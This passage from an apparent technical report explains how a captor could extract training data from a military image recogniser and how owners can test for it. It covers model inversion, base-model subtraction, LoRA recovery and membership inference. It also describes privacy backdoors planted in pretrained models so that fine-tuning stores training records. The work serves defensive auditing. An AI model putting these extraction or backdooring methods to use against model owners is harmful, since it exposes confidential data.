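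A classifier can also hold exact copies of training images if somebody hid them in its weights. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* describes GradLock, an attack that does this during training through a compromised open-source component. Anyone who knows the method can then read the images back with no searching. Two bits from each of the example recogniser's 10 million weights would hold about 150 uncompressed patches. None of the attacks described above is designed to find images hidden this way, so the owner has to check the training software. Retraining in a clean environment would remove the images.

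### The reconstruction test

Testers need a set of unseen images that are as similar as possible to the sensitive ones. Suppose the owner has 500 classified images that the developer never used, showing the same vehicles. The test then has five steps.

1. **Choose the records.** Intelligence staff pick 500 of the 6,000 classified training images, giving priority to those that would do the most harm if exposed. They match the two sets for vehicle, sensor and viewing angle. The unseen images should come from different flights, because neighbouring video frames are almost identical and would make a real recovery look like a match with both sets.
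2. **Check that the attack works.** Testers train the same network on only 100 of the chosen images and attack it, then repeat with 500 and 2,000. If the attack fails even with 100, its failure on the full model will mean nothing.
3. **Attack the real model with full access.** Testers get the weights before rounding, the preprocessing code, the public base model and the training settings.
4. **Score every output twice.** Testers find the most similar training image and the most similar unseen image.
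5. **Select as a captor would.** Testers group the outputs and pick the most promising without looking at the training images. The owner then checks whether they picked any real recoveries.

For the fourth step, the published work often uses structural similarity, which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. Haim and colleagues count a score above 0.4 as a good reconstruction. That threshold comes from tiny colour photographs, and two thermal patches with plain backgrounds could exceed it without showing the same vehicle. Testers should therefore compare only the area around the vehicle at first, and look at the gap between the two scores:

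| Output | Nearest training image | Nearest unseen image | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.35 | Probably a recovered photograph |
| B | 0.55 | 0.53 | Typical of the class |
| C | 0.20 | 0.21 | Failed search |

Without the unseen images, output B would count as a success. If the attack has learned only what the class looks like, about half of the outputs should be closer to a training image and half to an unseen one. With 200 distinct outputs, anything from 86 to 114 closer to a training image is consistent with chance. A count of 130 would suggest that about 60 outputs reflect particular training images, since the other 140 would split evenly. An even split can still include one or two true recoveries, so somebody has to inspect the outputs that are much closer to a training image than to any unseen one.

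The comparison must use equal numbers of classified training images and unseen images. Scoring outputs against all 6,000 classified images but only 500 unseen ones would make recovery look more common than it is, because a larger set is more likely to contain a close match by chance. Testers can search the other 5,500 classified images afterwards for near-copies, but should leave them out of the count. If the owner has no unused images, it can train a second recogniser without the 500 chosen classified images and attack both recognisers. If outputs from both resemble those images equally well, the resemblance did not come from memorisation.

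A cleared analyst should also say what each probable recovery discloses. A blurred picture with a similarity of 0.45 may be harmless, or it may show a distinctive courtyard from which the vehicle's owner could work out where the camera was.

If the test finds nothing, the report should name the attacks, the number of runs, the computing time and the largest training set on which each attack worked. For the example recogniser, reconstruction will probably work with 100 images, weaken at 500 and fail at 40,000. The weights might still contain the 6,000 classified images that these methods failed to recover. Between 2022 and 2024, published attacks progressed from 32-pixel pictures to 224-pixel photographs. The owner should repeat the test when somebody recovers images from a fully fine-tuned convolutional network, or from a training set of tens of thousands.

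## Testing models adapted from public base models

The example recogniser started as a public model, so a captor can download that model and compare it with the captured weights. The differences come from the developer's training. The captor can therefore separate the private part of the model from the public part, and can use the public model as a baseline when trying to infer the training data. The same is true of a language model that an army has fine-tuned on its own documents, such as an assistant on a captured ground-station laptop. Most of the published experiments used language models, and some of their methods don't work on a recogniser with twelve outputs.

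### Subtracting the base

The captor subtracts each public weight from the matching weight in the captured model. If a weight is 0.412 in the public model and 0.415 in the captured one, fine-tuning raised it by 0.003. Only the final layer has no public counterpart, because the developer replaced the public model's classes with its own twelve. With the layer size assumed earlier for the export version, that layer holds 3,084 numbers, all private.

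Storing weights as 8-bit numbers makes it harder to compare a captured model with its public base model. Suppose the weights in one layer run from −0.508 to 0.508, so the 255 available values are 0.004 apart. If fine-tuning changed each weight by 0.001, rounding would hide the change in about three-quarters of the weights and enlarge it to 0.004 in the rest. A captor who rounds the public model in the same way therefore learns little from any single weight. But the average change over thousands of weights is still about 0.001, so methods that combine the weights of a whole layer can use it.

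Developers often leave a base model's early layers unchanged and train only the later ones. The captor can identify the base from the unchanged layers, because millions of weights don't match by chance. Unchanged layers also help a captor recover the private weights by measuring the chip's power use or emissions. If the recogniser's first 6 million weights are public, the captor can calculate the inputs to the first private layer and start there, although deep layers remain the hardest to recover.

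### When the captor does not know the base

Even if a developer deletes the base model's name from the munition's files, the captor still has the architecture, which narrows the search, and can compare the weights with every public model of that design. A thousand candidates of 10 MB each take up only 10 GB. The right one should stand out because fine-tuning usually changes the weights very little. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research for this.

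The developer could also reorder the units within each layer, which changes the positions of the weights but not the model's answers. The captor can probably undo this by matching each unit to the most similar one in each candidate base model. Hiding a public base is therefore likely to delay a state laboratory by days rather than months.

### LoRA adapters

Many developers adapt large models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They freeze a layer's original weights, W, and train two much smaller tables of numbers, B and A, whose product they add to W:

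adapted layer = W + B × A

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. In an adapter of rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 131,072 values, 0.78 percent as many as W. Horvath and colleagues point out in their work on electromagnetic measurements that a thief who already has the public base needs only these values. All of them are specific to the developer's task.

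The developer can store the adapter as a separate file or merge it by adding B × A to the original weights. Merging changes nearly all 16.8 million weights, but a captor who has the base model can calculate the full change from a small fraction of them. With a rank of 1, every row of the change is a multiple of every other row. If the first row is 2, 4, 6 and the second row starts with 1, the rest of the second row must be 2, 3. With a rank of 16, the captor can read sixteen suitable rows and sixteen suitable columns of the merged layer and calculate all the others. That is about 131,000 weights, almost exactly the size of the adapter. Rounding the merged weights to 8 bits would make the calculation less accurate, and the captor would have to read more weights to compensate.

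A small adapter can hold less training data than a full set of weights. If the example recogniser's adapter had 100,000 8-bit values, it would have 2.5 bytes for each of the 40,000 training images, compared with 250 bytes when the developer trains all the weights. The whole adapter would be about as large as six uncompressed patches of 128 by 128 pixels. Reconstructing the full training set is therefore even less plausible, but a captor may still be able to tell whether a particular image was in it.

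### Recovering a private base from several variants

A developer might keep its base model private so that nobody can subtract it. This fails if the captor collects several models that the developer adapted from it with LoRA, as Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) showed in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*. Their method needs no training data and never runs the models. It works on each layer separately:

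1. Average the variants to get a first estimate of the base.
2. Subtract this estimate from each variant and keep only the strongest patterns in the difference, as many as the adapter's rank. These are the estimated adapters.
3. Subtract each estimated adapter from its variant and average the results to get a better estimate of the base.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimate stops changing.

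Estimating the original weights from five variants of a public image classifier gave a mean squared error of around 10⁻¹⁶, compared with about 10⁻⁵ from averaging the variants. Five variants were also enough for Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Mistral, a language model with 7 billion weights, needed eight or twelve, depending on the type of fine-tuning, and the calculation took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards. Horwitz and colleagues know of no defence. They did not attack models whose developers had fine-tuned all the weights, and they expect those to be the hardest case.

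Thirty captured munitions with identical weights count as one variant, but software updates and export versions provide more. If a developer trains a new adapter on the same private base every quarter, a captor who obtains each release has five variants after a year. Five foreign customers with different versions could get five variants immediately by cooperating.

The captor can also check which models share a base. The difference between the weights of two LoRA variants has a low rank if they share a base and a much higher rank if they don't. Horwitz and colleagues used this to pick out a model made from Stable Diffusion 1.4 among variants of version 1.5. A captor could use the same check to learn whether the models in two manufacturers' munitions came from a common base. Rounding the weights to 8 bits would probably make both the check and the recovery less precise.

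### What comparison reveals about language models

Once the captor has both the adapted model and its base, the next step is to find out what the developer taught it. Minder and colleagues did this by comparing activations, the intermediate values that a network calculates while it processes an input. They fed 10,000 samples of ordinary web text to both models and averaged the difference at each of the first five words or word fragments:

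δ = average of (adapted model's activations − base model's activations)

None of the text was related to the fine-tuning. The researchers identified the words most closely associated with δ, and added δ to the adapted model's activations while the model answered everyday questions. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the associated words included "culinary", and adding δ made the model start writing about cakes when they asked it for a joke about a physicist.

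To measure how much this disclosed, the team gave the results to an AI agent that had to describe the fine-tuning of 33 models and could ask each model five questions. It identified the general subject for 91 percent of the models and gave a detailed and mostly correct description for 30 percent. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no activation differences identified the subject for 39 percent and gave such a description for only 1 percent. Language models did the grading, which adds some noise, but not enough to explain the gap.

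The captor doesn't need the exact base model. In ten cases, the team used an earlier version, from before its developers had trained it to hold conversations, and the agent did about as well.

These results probably overstate the risk for a model trained on varied data. Each of the 33 models had learned from a narrow set of examples, and Minder and colleagues believe that the models overfitted to the subject those examples shared. Broad training for conversation left little or no trace. When the team added 4,000 unrelated texts to a fine-tuning set of 40,000, the traces became much weaker, and with 40,000 unrelated texts the agent usually failed to name the subject. However, adding unrelated texts also made some models learn less of what the team wanted to teach them. An army that fine-tunes a model only on one missile's maintenance manuals would be using data almost as narrow as the data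 in these tests.

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, used the difference in weights between the base and adapted models to search public text for a substitute training set. For each public document, they calculated the direction in which training on it would push the base model's weights. They then chose documents whose combined effect matched the actual difference.

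Suppose a simplified model has two weights, and fine-tuning changed them by 3 and 1. Document A would push them by 2 and 1, and document B by −1 and 2. Multiplying each push by the actual change and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 for A and 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1 for B, so the method picks A.

For each of several text classifiers, the team chose 1,000 Wikipedia passages, labelled them with the captured model and trained a new classifier on them. The table gives the new classifiers' accuracy in percent.

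| Task | Random passages | Passages chosen from the weight difference | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 4 classes | 66 | 80 | 88 |
| Encyclopaedia entries, 14 classes | 40 | 60 | 88 |
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 55 | 64 | 81 |

None of the chosen passages came from the real training set, so the method reproduced what the model had learned from the data without recovering any of the data itself. A captor who already has the weights gains little from another working copy. The chosen documents might still indicate which subjects the secret training documents covered. Morris and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows some training settings, such as the optimisation method and the number of steps, which a captor might have to guess.

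### Membership inference with the base as a reference

Membership inference usually relies on a model making smaller errors on its training records. But a record may also have a low error because it is easy, and comparing the adapted model with its base helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose report A has an average error of 3.0 under the base model and 2.1 under the adapted model, while report B has 2.0 and 1.9. B looks more like a training record under the adapted model alone. But adaptation reduced the error on A by 0.9 and the error on B by only 0.1, so A is the better guess.

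*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) used LoRA to adapt three language models, with 1.5, 2.8 and 7 billion weights, each to news articles, conversations and medical exam questions. Each task used 8,000 to 10,000 training examples. The paper then tested how well attacks could distinguish 512 training examples from 512 others. It measured success by the AUC, the chance that an attack gives a random training example a higher score than a random outside example. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

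The best attack on the largest model's medical data scored 0.689 without the public base model as a reference and 0.775 with it. The score rose from 0.735 to 0.765 for news and from 0.687 to 0.721 for conversations. An earlier study had found that LoRA fine-tuning was not vulnerable to membership inference, but Ran and colleagues point out that it tested only one attack. The public base, which was free, also worked better as a reference than models the team had trained on similar news data.

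The risk depended on how long the developer had trained the model and which layers had LoRA adapters. These scores come from models trained for three passes over the data, and after ten passes the best scores approached 1. In the largest model, leaving adapters off two types of layer lowered the best score on news from 0.765 to 0.620, although the total adapter size stayed about the same. This did little harm on news and conversations but moderate harm on the medical questions. A tester should therefore record which layers have adapters as well as how large the adapters are.

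An AUC of 0.775 does not show whether a captor could identify any particular record with confidence. Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025) give a more useful figure in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They put similar examples in the prompt before the tested record and measured how much the model's prediction of that record improved. Predictions improved little for training records, because the model had already learned from them, and more for other records.

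On a set of news summaries, the attack identified 51.8 percent of the training records while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. The best comparable earlier method the paper cites identified 19.5 percent. On medical conversations, the attack had an AUC of 0.942. It needs neither the base model nor the adapted model's weights, so sealing a language model in protected hardware would not stop it if the device still returned the probability of each word.

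### What carries over to an image recogniser

The in-context attack has no direct equivalent for the example recogniser, which takes one image at a time and can't read examples from a prompt. Using the base as a reference also takes extra work, because a public image classifier has no output for a particular armoured vehicle, whereas a public language model can score any secret report immediately. The captor has to give the base a new twelve-class final layer and train it on other images of the same vehicles, and the quality of those images limits how reliable the comparison is.

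The subject of the training data is also harder to read from a recogniser's activations than from a language model's. Minder and colleagues could turn activation differences into words because language models produce words. With a recogniser, an analyst would have to search for images that shift the base model's activations in the same direction. The team did find weaker but partly detectable traces in models that handle both images and text and that developers had adapted to particular fields. A munition's subject is hardly a secret, since everyone knows that it looks for vehicles. The useful discoveries would be narrower, such as a type of vehicle that the developer trained the model on and then removed from its outputs.

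Images are in one respect easier to attack than text, because an attacker can adjust pixels gradually until they fit the weights. The reconstruction methods described earlier do this, including the one that compares a model with its starting weights. Words have no intermediate values, so Morris and colleagues had to choose from existing documents.

Researchers have recovered private base weights from image classifiers, but the membership-inference figures for models with a public base come from language models. Those figures are a reason to test the recogniser, but they are not an estimate of the result.

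### Base models altered to leak

An adversary may have tampered with the base model. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered pretrained models so that later fine-tuning would store some of the fine-tuning examples in the weights.

When an image passes through a unit during training, each weight changes by the pixel value it multiplies times some factor, and the unit's constant changes by that factor alone. Suppose an image has pixel values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and training lowers the three weights by 0.08, 0.36 and 0.20 and the constant by 0.40. Dividing each weight's change by the constant's change gives the original pixel values. Normally, later images change the same weights, and the changes mix together. To prevent this, Feng and Tramèr set certain units to respond to very few images and to switch off after the first one, which preserves that image in the weights until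 training ends.

In a small network with 64 of these units, most of the recovered photographs were indistinguishable from the originals. The pair also altered two larger models, one for images and one for text, and recovered dozens of fine-tuning examples. The altered image model stored a smaller grey copy of each picture, so less would be lost with infrared images, which are already grey.

A unit switches off reliably only if the network misclassifies the image that triggers it. The alteration makes the network's answer to that image almost random, so with twelve classes the network misclassifies it about 11 times in 12. If 64 such units each captured one of the example recogniser's training images, about 59 images would survive. About nine of those would be classified, since 15 percent of the training images are. These estimates are rough because the experiments did not cover a convolutional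 recogniser with 8-bit weights.

The attacker must supply the base model and later obtain the adapted version. A hostile state could publish a useful model for aerial images, then wait to capture drones that run adapted versions of it. An arms supplier is in an even better position. If a buyer trains its own recogniser from the supplier's starting weights, and the supplier's engineers maintain the munitions, those engineers could recover the buyer's training images from the adapted weights.

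Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one training record can affect a model, helps only if the limit is strict. Developers often accept loose limits, with an epsilon above 9, because ordinary attacks reveal much less than the theory allows. By altering the base model, Feng and Tramèr leaked nearly as much as the theory allows. Their attack assumes that the developer trains all the weights, and they left LoRA to future work. LoRA freezes the base's weights and trains a small adapter, which should stop this attack from storing images in the base, but an attacker might be able to use the adapter instead.

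A different paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), describes altered base models that make membership inference more accurate. The method works on both image and language models. The paper recommends checking a pretrained model at least as thoroughly as any other part of the training process, and insisting on checksums, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed. A checksum catches an altered copy uploaded by someone else, but not an alteration made by the original publisher.

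### Running the tests

Testers should have the base model from the start of the data attacks, even if the developer has tried to hide it. Five tests follow from the evidence:

1. **Find the base.** Testers get the adapted model without its documentation and record how long they take to identify the base. If they fail, the owner names it and they carry on.
2. **Compare the weights.** Testers report how much each layer changed and which layers match exactly. If the developer merged a LoRA adapter, they try to rebuild it.
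3. **Probe for topics.** One analyst gets only the adapted model and another also gets the base. Both write down what they think the training data contains, and the owner compares their answers.
4. **Attack the training data with and without the base.** Testers repeat the membership and reconstruction attacks both ways. The owner should judge the model by the stronger result.
5. **Repeat with a control.** The developer adapts the same base using only the 34,000 unclassified images, and the testers run the third and fourth tests on it.

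For a recogniser, the fourth test needs two references, as property inference does. To make them, the testers train the base model's new final layer once on the owner's unclassified images and, separately, once on images that a captor could plausibly collect.

Testers must check the base model for alterations before the developer trains it on secret data. The developer fine-tunes the candidate base on harmless images, and the testers search each unit's weight changes for copies of them. The testers should also run membership inference on the fine-tuned model and on a second model, fine-tuned on the same images from a different publisher's base. If the candidate leaks far more than the second model, the developer should reject it, even if no one can explain the difference. Passing these checks rules out only the kinds of alteration the testers know how to find.

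### Choosing the base and the form of the adapter

| Choice | What the captor loses | What the captor can still do | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the adapter into the weights | A separate file of private values | Subtract a public base and rebuild the adapter | Almost none |
| Keep the adapter separate | All the private values in it, if the device erases it in time | Copy a small file that contains only private values | Extra software and a file to guard |
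| Hide the base's identity | A few hours or days | Compare the weights with public models | More difficult maintenance |
| Adapt a private base | A reference model to download | Recover the base from several LoRA variants | A large collection of images |
| Train from scratch on the 40,000 images | Any base to compare with | Run every attack that needs only the final weights | Probably lower accuracy |

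A merged model is no larger or slower than its base, but the owner should not rely on merging for protection. A separate adapter is easier to protect because it is small. A device can erase 100 kB faster than 10 MB, or keep the adapter in protected hardware while the public base runs outside it. If those measures fail, the captor gets the private part already separated from the base. The captor often gets the base's name too, since a LoRA file's metadata typically includes it, according to Ran and colleagues.

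Training from scratch could make some attacks more effective. With only 40,000 images and no public starting point, a network of 10 million weights is more likely to overfit, and overfitting is the main reason membership inference works. A private base trained on a large unclassified collection avoids much of that problem. If the developer then fine-tunes all the weights, the published method for recovering the base from LoRA variants doesn't apply.

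A public base with a verified checksum and a clean result on the harmless images is a reasonable choice for the example recogniser. A captor can easily find a widely used base, but hiding it would gain little, and other researchers are more likely to have examined it for alterations. If the developer later changes the base, even to a newer release of the same one, the testers have to repeat the checks, because the old results apply only to the old starting weights.

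## Using a membership-inference audit as an acceptance criterion

A membership-inference audit produces a rate, so an owner can set a limit before testing starts, whereas many of the tests described so far rely on a judgement, such as whether a blurred picture shows a real courtyard. Membership is also the easiest thing to learn about a training image, because the attacker already has the image and only needs to find out whether it was used in training. If skilled testers can't tell the training images from others, a captor is unlikely to reconstruct them. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, favour the audit for similar reasons: it has a standard form, and theory links success at membership inference to success at stronger attacks.

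### Membership as a hypothesis test

The tester uses a membership-inference attack to judge whether the model trained on a candidate image. The attack turns the model's response to the image into a score and flags the image as a member of the training set if the score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both rates.

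The simplest score is the loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. As with the language models discussed earlier, a low loss may mean only that the record is easy to classify.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, deal with this by working out what score to expect for each image in both cases. Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, has six steps:

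1. The attacker collects images similar to the target model's training data and adds the candidate.
2. The attacker trains many comparison models (researchers call them shadow models) on random halves of the collection, so that about half of the models train on the candidate.
3. The attacker runs the candidate through every comparison model and converts each probability p into φ = ln(p / (1 − p)). These values roughly follow a bell curve, whereas the probabilities themselves bunch up near 0 or 1.
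4. The attacker fits one bell curve to the values from models that trained on the candidate and another to the rest.
5. The attacker runs the candidate through the target model and calculates φ.
6. The attacker divides the height of the "trained on it" curve at that value by the height of the other curve, and flags the image if the ratio is high enough.

The method rests on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. If the curves for members and non-members are right, no other test of the same measurement finds more members at the same false-positive rate.

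Suppose the example recogniser gives two images a probability of 0.98 for the correct class, so φ is 3.9 for both.

| | Steep view of a rare launcher | Clear side view of a common truck |
|---|---|---|
| Average φ if the model trained on it | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Average φ if it did not | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Standard deviation of both curves | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Likelihood ratio at φ = 3.9 | About 6 | Just under 1 |

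The launcher picture is probably a member, while the truck picture could be either, although the loss is the same for both.

Carlini and colleagues trained 256 comparison models for most of their datasets. Each image appeared in half of the training sets, so the same models could be used to test every candidate image. The attack worked just as well when the comparison models shared no images with the target's training set, so a captor could use its own infrared pictures if they were similar enough. A version that needs less compute trains no models on the candidate image and measures only how unusual the target's score would be for a non-member. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, its true-positive rate was at most 20 percent lower than the full attack's.

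### Attacks with fewer comparison models

Ordinary comparison models vary a great deal, so an attacker needs many of them to get reliable averages. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, reduced the number to ten by training the models to imitate the target.

In their attack, IMIA, the attacker trains a model to reproduce the target's probabilities on the attacker's own images, with extra weight on the correct class and the likeliest wrong one. This approximates how the target responds to images it has never seen. The attacker then continues training the imitation on selected images in the ordinary way, to approximate the target's response to images it has learned. The score is

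(s − s_unseen)² − (s − s_learned)²

where s is the target's score for the candidate and the other two are the imitations' averages. If s is 3.5, s_unseen is 2 and s_learned is 4, the result is 2.25 − 0.25 = 2. The positive number suggests membership.

IMIA took about 7 hours to attack a CIFAR-10 model on one data-centre graphics processor, compared with 142 hours for LiRA. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, IMIA identified 3.4 percent of members and LiRA 0.9 percent when the attacker could not train on the candidate records. When the attacker could train on them, IMIA identified 3.6 percent and LiRA 2.6 percent.

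The saving helps a captor more than an owner because each set of imitations fits only one target. A captor typically has only one target, while an owner who audits dozens of versions of a model can reuse a single batch of LiRA comparison models for all of them.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Many older studies report accuracy, the share of correct answers on an equal mix of members and non-members, where guessing scores 50 percent. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1 percent of people with certainty and guesses about the rest, and the other is right 50.05 percent of the time about everyone. The two attacks have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a serious threat.

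They found the same problem in real attacks on CIFAR-10 models:

| Attack | Average accuracy | Members identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag the images with the lowest loss | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| An earlier attack that makes confident guesses only about outliers | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The simple attack treats the lowest loss as the strongest evidence of membership, but only 48 percent of the images in the lowest-loss 1 percent were members. All of the images in the highest-loss 1 percent were non-members, so the attack's accuracy came from recognising non-members.

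The AUC has a similar weakness because it averages over every threshold, including those that flag more than half of the non-members. A counter-intelligence service that acts on a false alarm wastes months looking for a nonexistent source. Testers should therefore fix a low false-positive rate, commonly 0.1 percent, and report the true-positive rate at that level.

### A worked audit

Suppose the owner of the example recogniser tests 1,000 training images and 10,000 similar images that the developer held back.

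| | Flagged | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 12 of 1,000 | 1.2% | 0.62% to 2.1% |
| Non-members | 10 of 10,000 | 0.10% | 0.048% to 0.18% |

The attack is 12 times as likely to flag a member as a non-member. The intervals come from the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) method. For 12 flags, the lower end of the interval is the true rate at which 12 or more flags would occur 2.5 percent of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 12 or fewer would.

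An owner should compare the pass mark with the upper end of the confidence interval for the share of members flagged. Otherwise, very small tests would be the easiest to pass. If the attack flags none of 100 members, the true rate could still be 3.6 percent. With a pass mark of 1 percent and 1,000 members, the attack may flag at most three, because four would put the upper end at 1.02 percent. The table shows the results of applying this rule to different models, assuming independent results.

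| True share of members that the attack identifies | Chance that the model passes |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (no better than guessing) | 98% |
| 0.3% | 65% |
| 0.5% | 26% |
| 1% | 1% |

### What a flag is worth to a captor

Suppose a captor has 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are in the training set. At the rates above, the attack flags 1.2 members and 9.9 non-members on average, so only about 11 percent of flagged pictures are true members. In general, if a share π of the candidates are members, the share of correct flags is

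π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. If one candidate in ten is a member, the share of correct flags rises to 57 percent, and if half are members, to 92 percent. A captor with random pictures of military vehicles learns little. One with a folder stolen from the developer can be fairly sure.

A captor also has to choose the threshold without knowing any of the members. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) set thresholds this way for CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with standard precautions against overfitting. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001 percent and got 0.033 percent on average. When one candidate in 100 was a member, 67 percent of flags were correct on average, though this varied widely between models. Jebreel and Sánchez conclude that such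 flags are weak evidence about any individual, but an intelligence service might still find a list that is two-thirds correct useful.

The same study also measured the effect of training practice. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, LiRA identified 10.3 percent of the training members of an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, 2.7 percent when the model was trained with the precautions, and 0.5 percent when it also started from a public base model. The example recogniser started from a public model, so its result could be close to 0.5 percent. An audit with 1,000 members would pass a model with that rate about a quarter of the time, so an owner who cares about the difference between 0.1 and 0.5 percent needs a larger sample.

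### Differential privacy and its bound on the attack

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, give the formal definition of differential privacy, the limit on one record's influence mentioned earlier. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible outcomes,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

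If ε (epsilon) and δ are both zero, the record makes no difference. The term δ allows for a very small chance of a larger leak.

The bound on membership inference follows directly. Let S be all the trained models for which an attack would flag a certain image. If D contains the image and D′ does not, the probability on the left is the attack's true-positive rate and the one on the right is its false-positive rate:

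TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

This holds for every attack, including those that nobody has invented yet. The table ignores δ and assumes a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate | Highest share of correct flags if one candidate in 100 is a member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2.5 | 1.2% | 11% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 91% |

Developers get such a guarantee by adding noise during training, usually at some cost in accuracy. The example recogniser has no guarantee, but an audit can still use the inequality in reverse. Ignoring δ, an attack with the measured rates is possible only if

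ε ≥ ln(TPR / FPR)

The worked audit gives ln(1.2 / 0.1), or about 2.5. A more cautious calculation uses the lower end of the members' interval and the upper end of the non-members', and gives ln(0.62 / 0.18), or about 1.2. This result would be evidence against a developer's claim that its training method guaranteed an ε of 1. An audit cannot prove that a guarantee is true, because a low figure may only mean that the attack was weak.

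The usual confidence interval has also not been proven valid for the figure of 1.2. The definition concerns repeated training runs with and without one record, but the audit tested 1,000 records in a single model, and Steinke and colleagues point out that such results are not independent samples.

### Planted test records

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, show how an audit of randomly chosen images can miss the worst leaks. They used 20,000 CIFAR-10 models to measure the risk to each image separately. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the attack identified the most vulnerable image 99.9 percent of the time, but the average over all images was 4 percent. They also describe a defence that reveals whether one particular person is in the training set and nothing about anyone else. It passes the standard evaluation and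 looks safer as the dataset grows.

Training 20,000 versions of a weapon's recogniser is impractical. Aerni and colleagues used only 64 models and added each of 500 test records, known as canaries, to the training data of a random half of them. The audit's detection rate depended heavily on the choice of canaries. It was about 4 percent for random images, 63 percent for the 500 most vulnerable real images as a group, and close to 99.9 percent for images with random wrong labels. No general rule predicts a random wrong label, so a model that reproduces one has memorised the image.

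For the example recogniser, a planted record could be a truck labelled as a missile launcher. Planted records should differ from one another, because a model trained on many similar oddities learns them as a rule and memorises each one less. They must also suit the training method, since a model trained without labels will not memorise wrong ones. The developer should use mislabelled images only to train copies made for the audit, not the model deployed in a munition, which must tell trucks from launchers.

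### Auditing from one training run

Steinke and colleagues reduced the cost further, to a single training run:

1. The auditor prepares a set of planted records and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training set.
2. The developer trains the model once on the chosen records and all the ordinary data.
3. The auditor scores every planted record, guesses that the highest-scoring ones were in the training set and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about the rest.
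4. The auditor counts the correct guesses.

If the training method is differentially private with δ at zero, each guess is right with a probability of at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1), which is 73 percent for an ε of 1 and 98 percent for an ε of 4. Steinke and colleagues proved that the auditor can treat the guesses almost like results from separate training runs, because the coin tosses are independent. If 90 of 100 guesses are right, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is at least 84 percent, and therefore that ε is at least 1.6. Even if all 100 were right, the auditor could conclude only that ε is at least 3.5, so a small audit can't measure how much a very leaky model leaks.

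On a CIFAR-10 model with a proven limit of 4, the method found a lower bound of 1.8, and the planted records reduced accuracy by less than 5 percent. That result assumes an auditor who sees the weights after every training step, which Steinke and colleagues call white-box access. A captor has only the final weights, and they call that level of access black-box, so an owner should ask which kind an audit report means.

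Later work has looked for better bounds. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) notes that the method gives loose bounds even for the simple case of adding Gaussian noise to a result, however carefully the auditor chooses the settings. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a 2024 alternative that gives better estimates, in which the developer trains on one record from each small set and the auditor guesses which one. But Jälkö and colleagues consider the reliability of one-run audits fundamentally limited, so an owner who has the computing capacity for several dozen training runs should use a multi-run audit instead.

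### Two sources of error in the comparison models

Jälkö and colleagues found that common ways of running the comparison overstate the leak. Testers usually draw every comparison model's training set from the same pool of images. Because these sets overlap, the models resemble one another more than models trained on fresh data would, and the two bell curves come out too narrow. If each model trains on half of the pool, the variance can be half of what it should be, and an attack with a true AUC of 0.69 would appear to score 0.76.

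The simple correction divides the variance by 1 − N/N₊, where N is the size of each training set and N₊ is the size of the pool. It needs no extra models, but it assumes that all the variation comes from the choice of data. On one dataset, it overcorrected when each model trained on a large share of the pool. Estimating the other sources of variation from two different values of N/N₊ worked better but needs more models.

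The other error comes from using one threshold for every image. An average false-positive rate of 0.1 percent may combine a rate of 1 percent for some images with almost zero for others. Testers can fix this by subtracting the average of each image's non-member scores from its score and dividing by their standard deviation before applying the threshold. In the experiments, this brought the result close to the true average even with 64 comparison models.

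### A sample criterion

The criterion below is an illustration for the example recogniser. It assumes that the 6,000 classified images came from 60 collection missions. The developer trains 64 audit copies of the model from the same public base and with the same settings. Each mission's images, and each planted image, go into the training data for a random half of the copies. If one copy takes three hours to train, all 64 take eight days on one processor.

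| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Unit of membership | A collection mission for classified images; a single image for planted ones |
| Access | Weights before and after rounding, preprocessing code, public base model and training settings |
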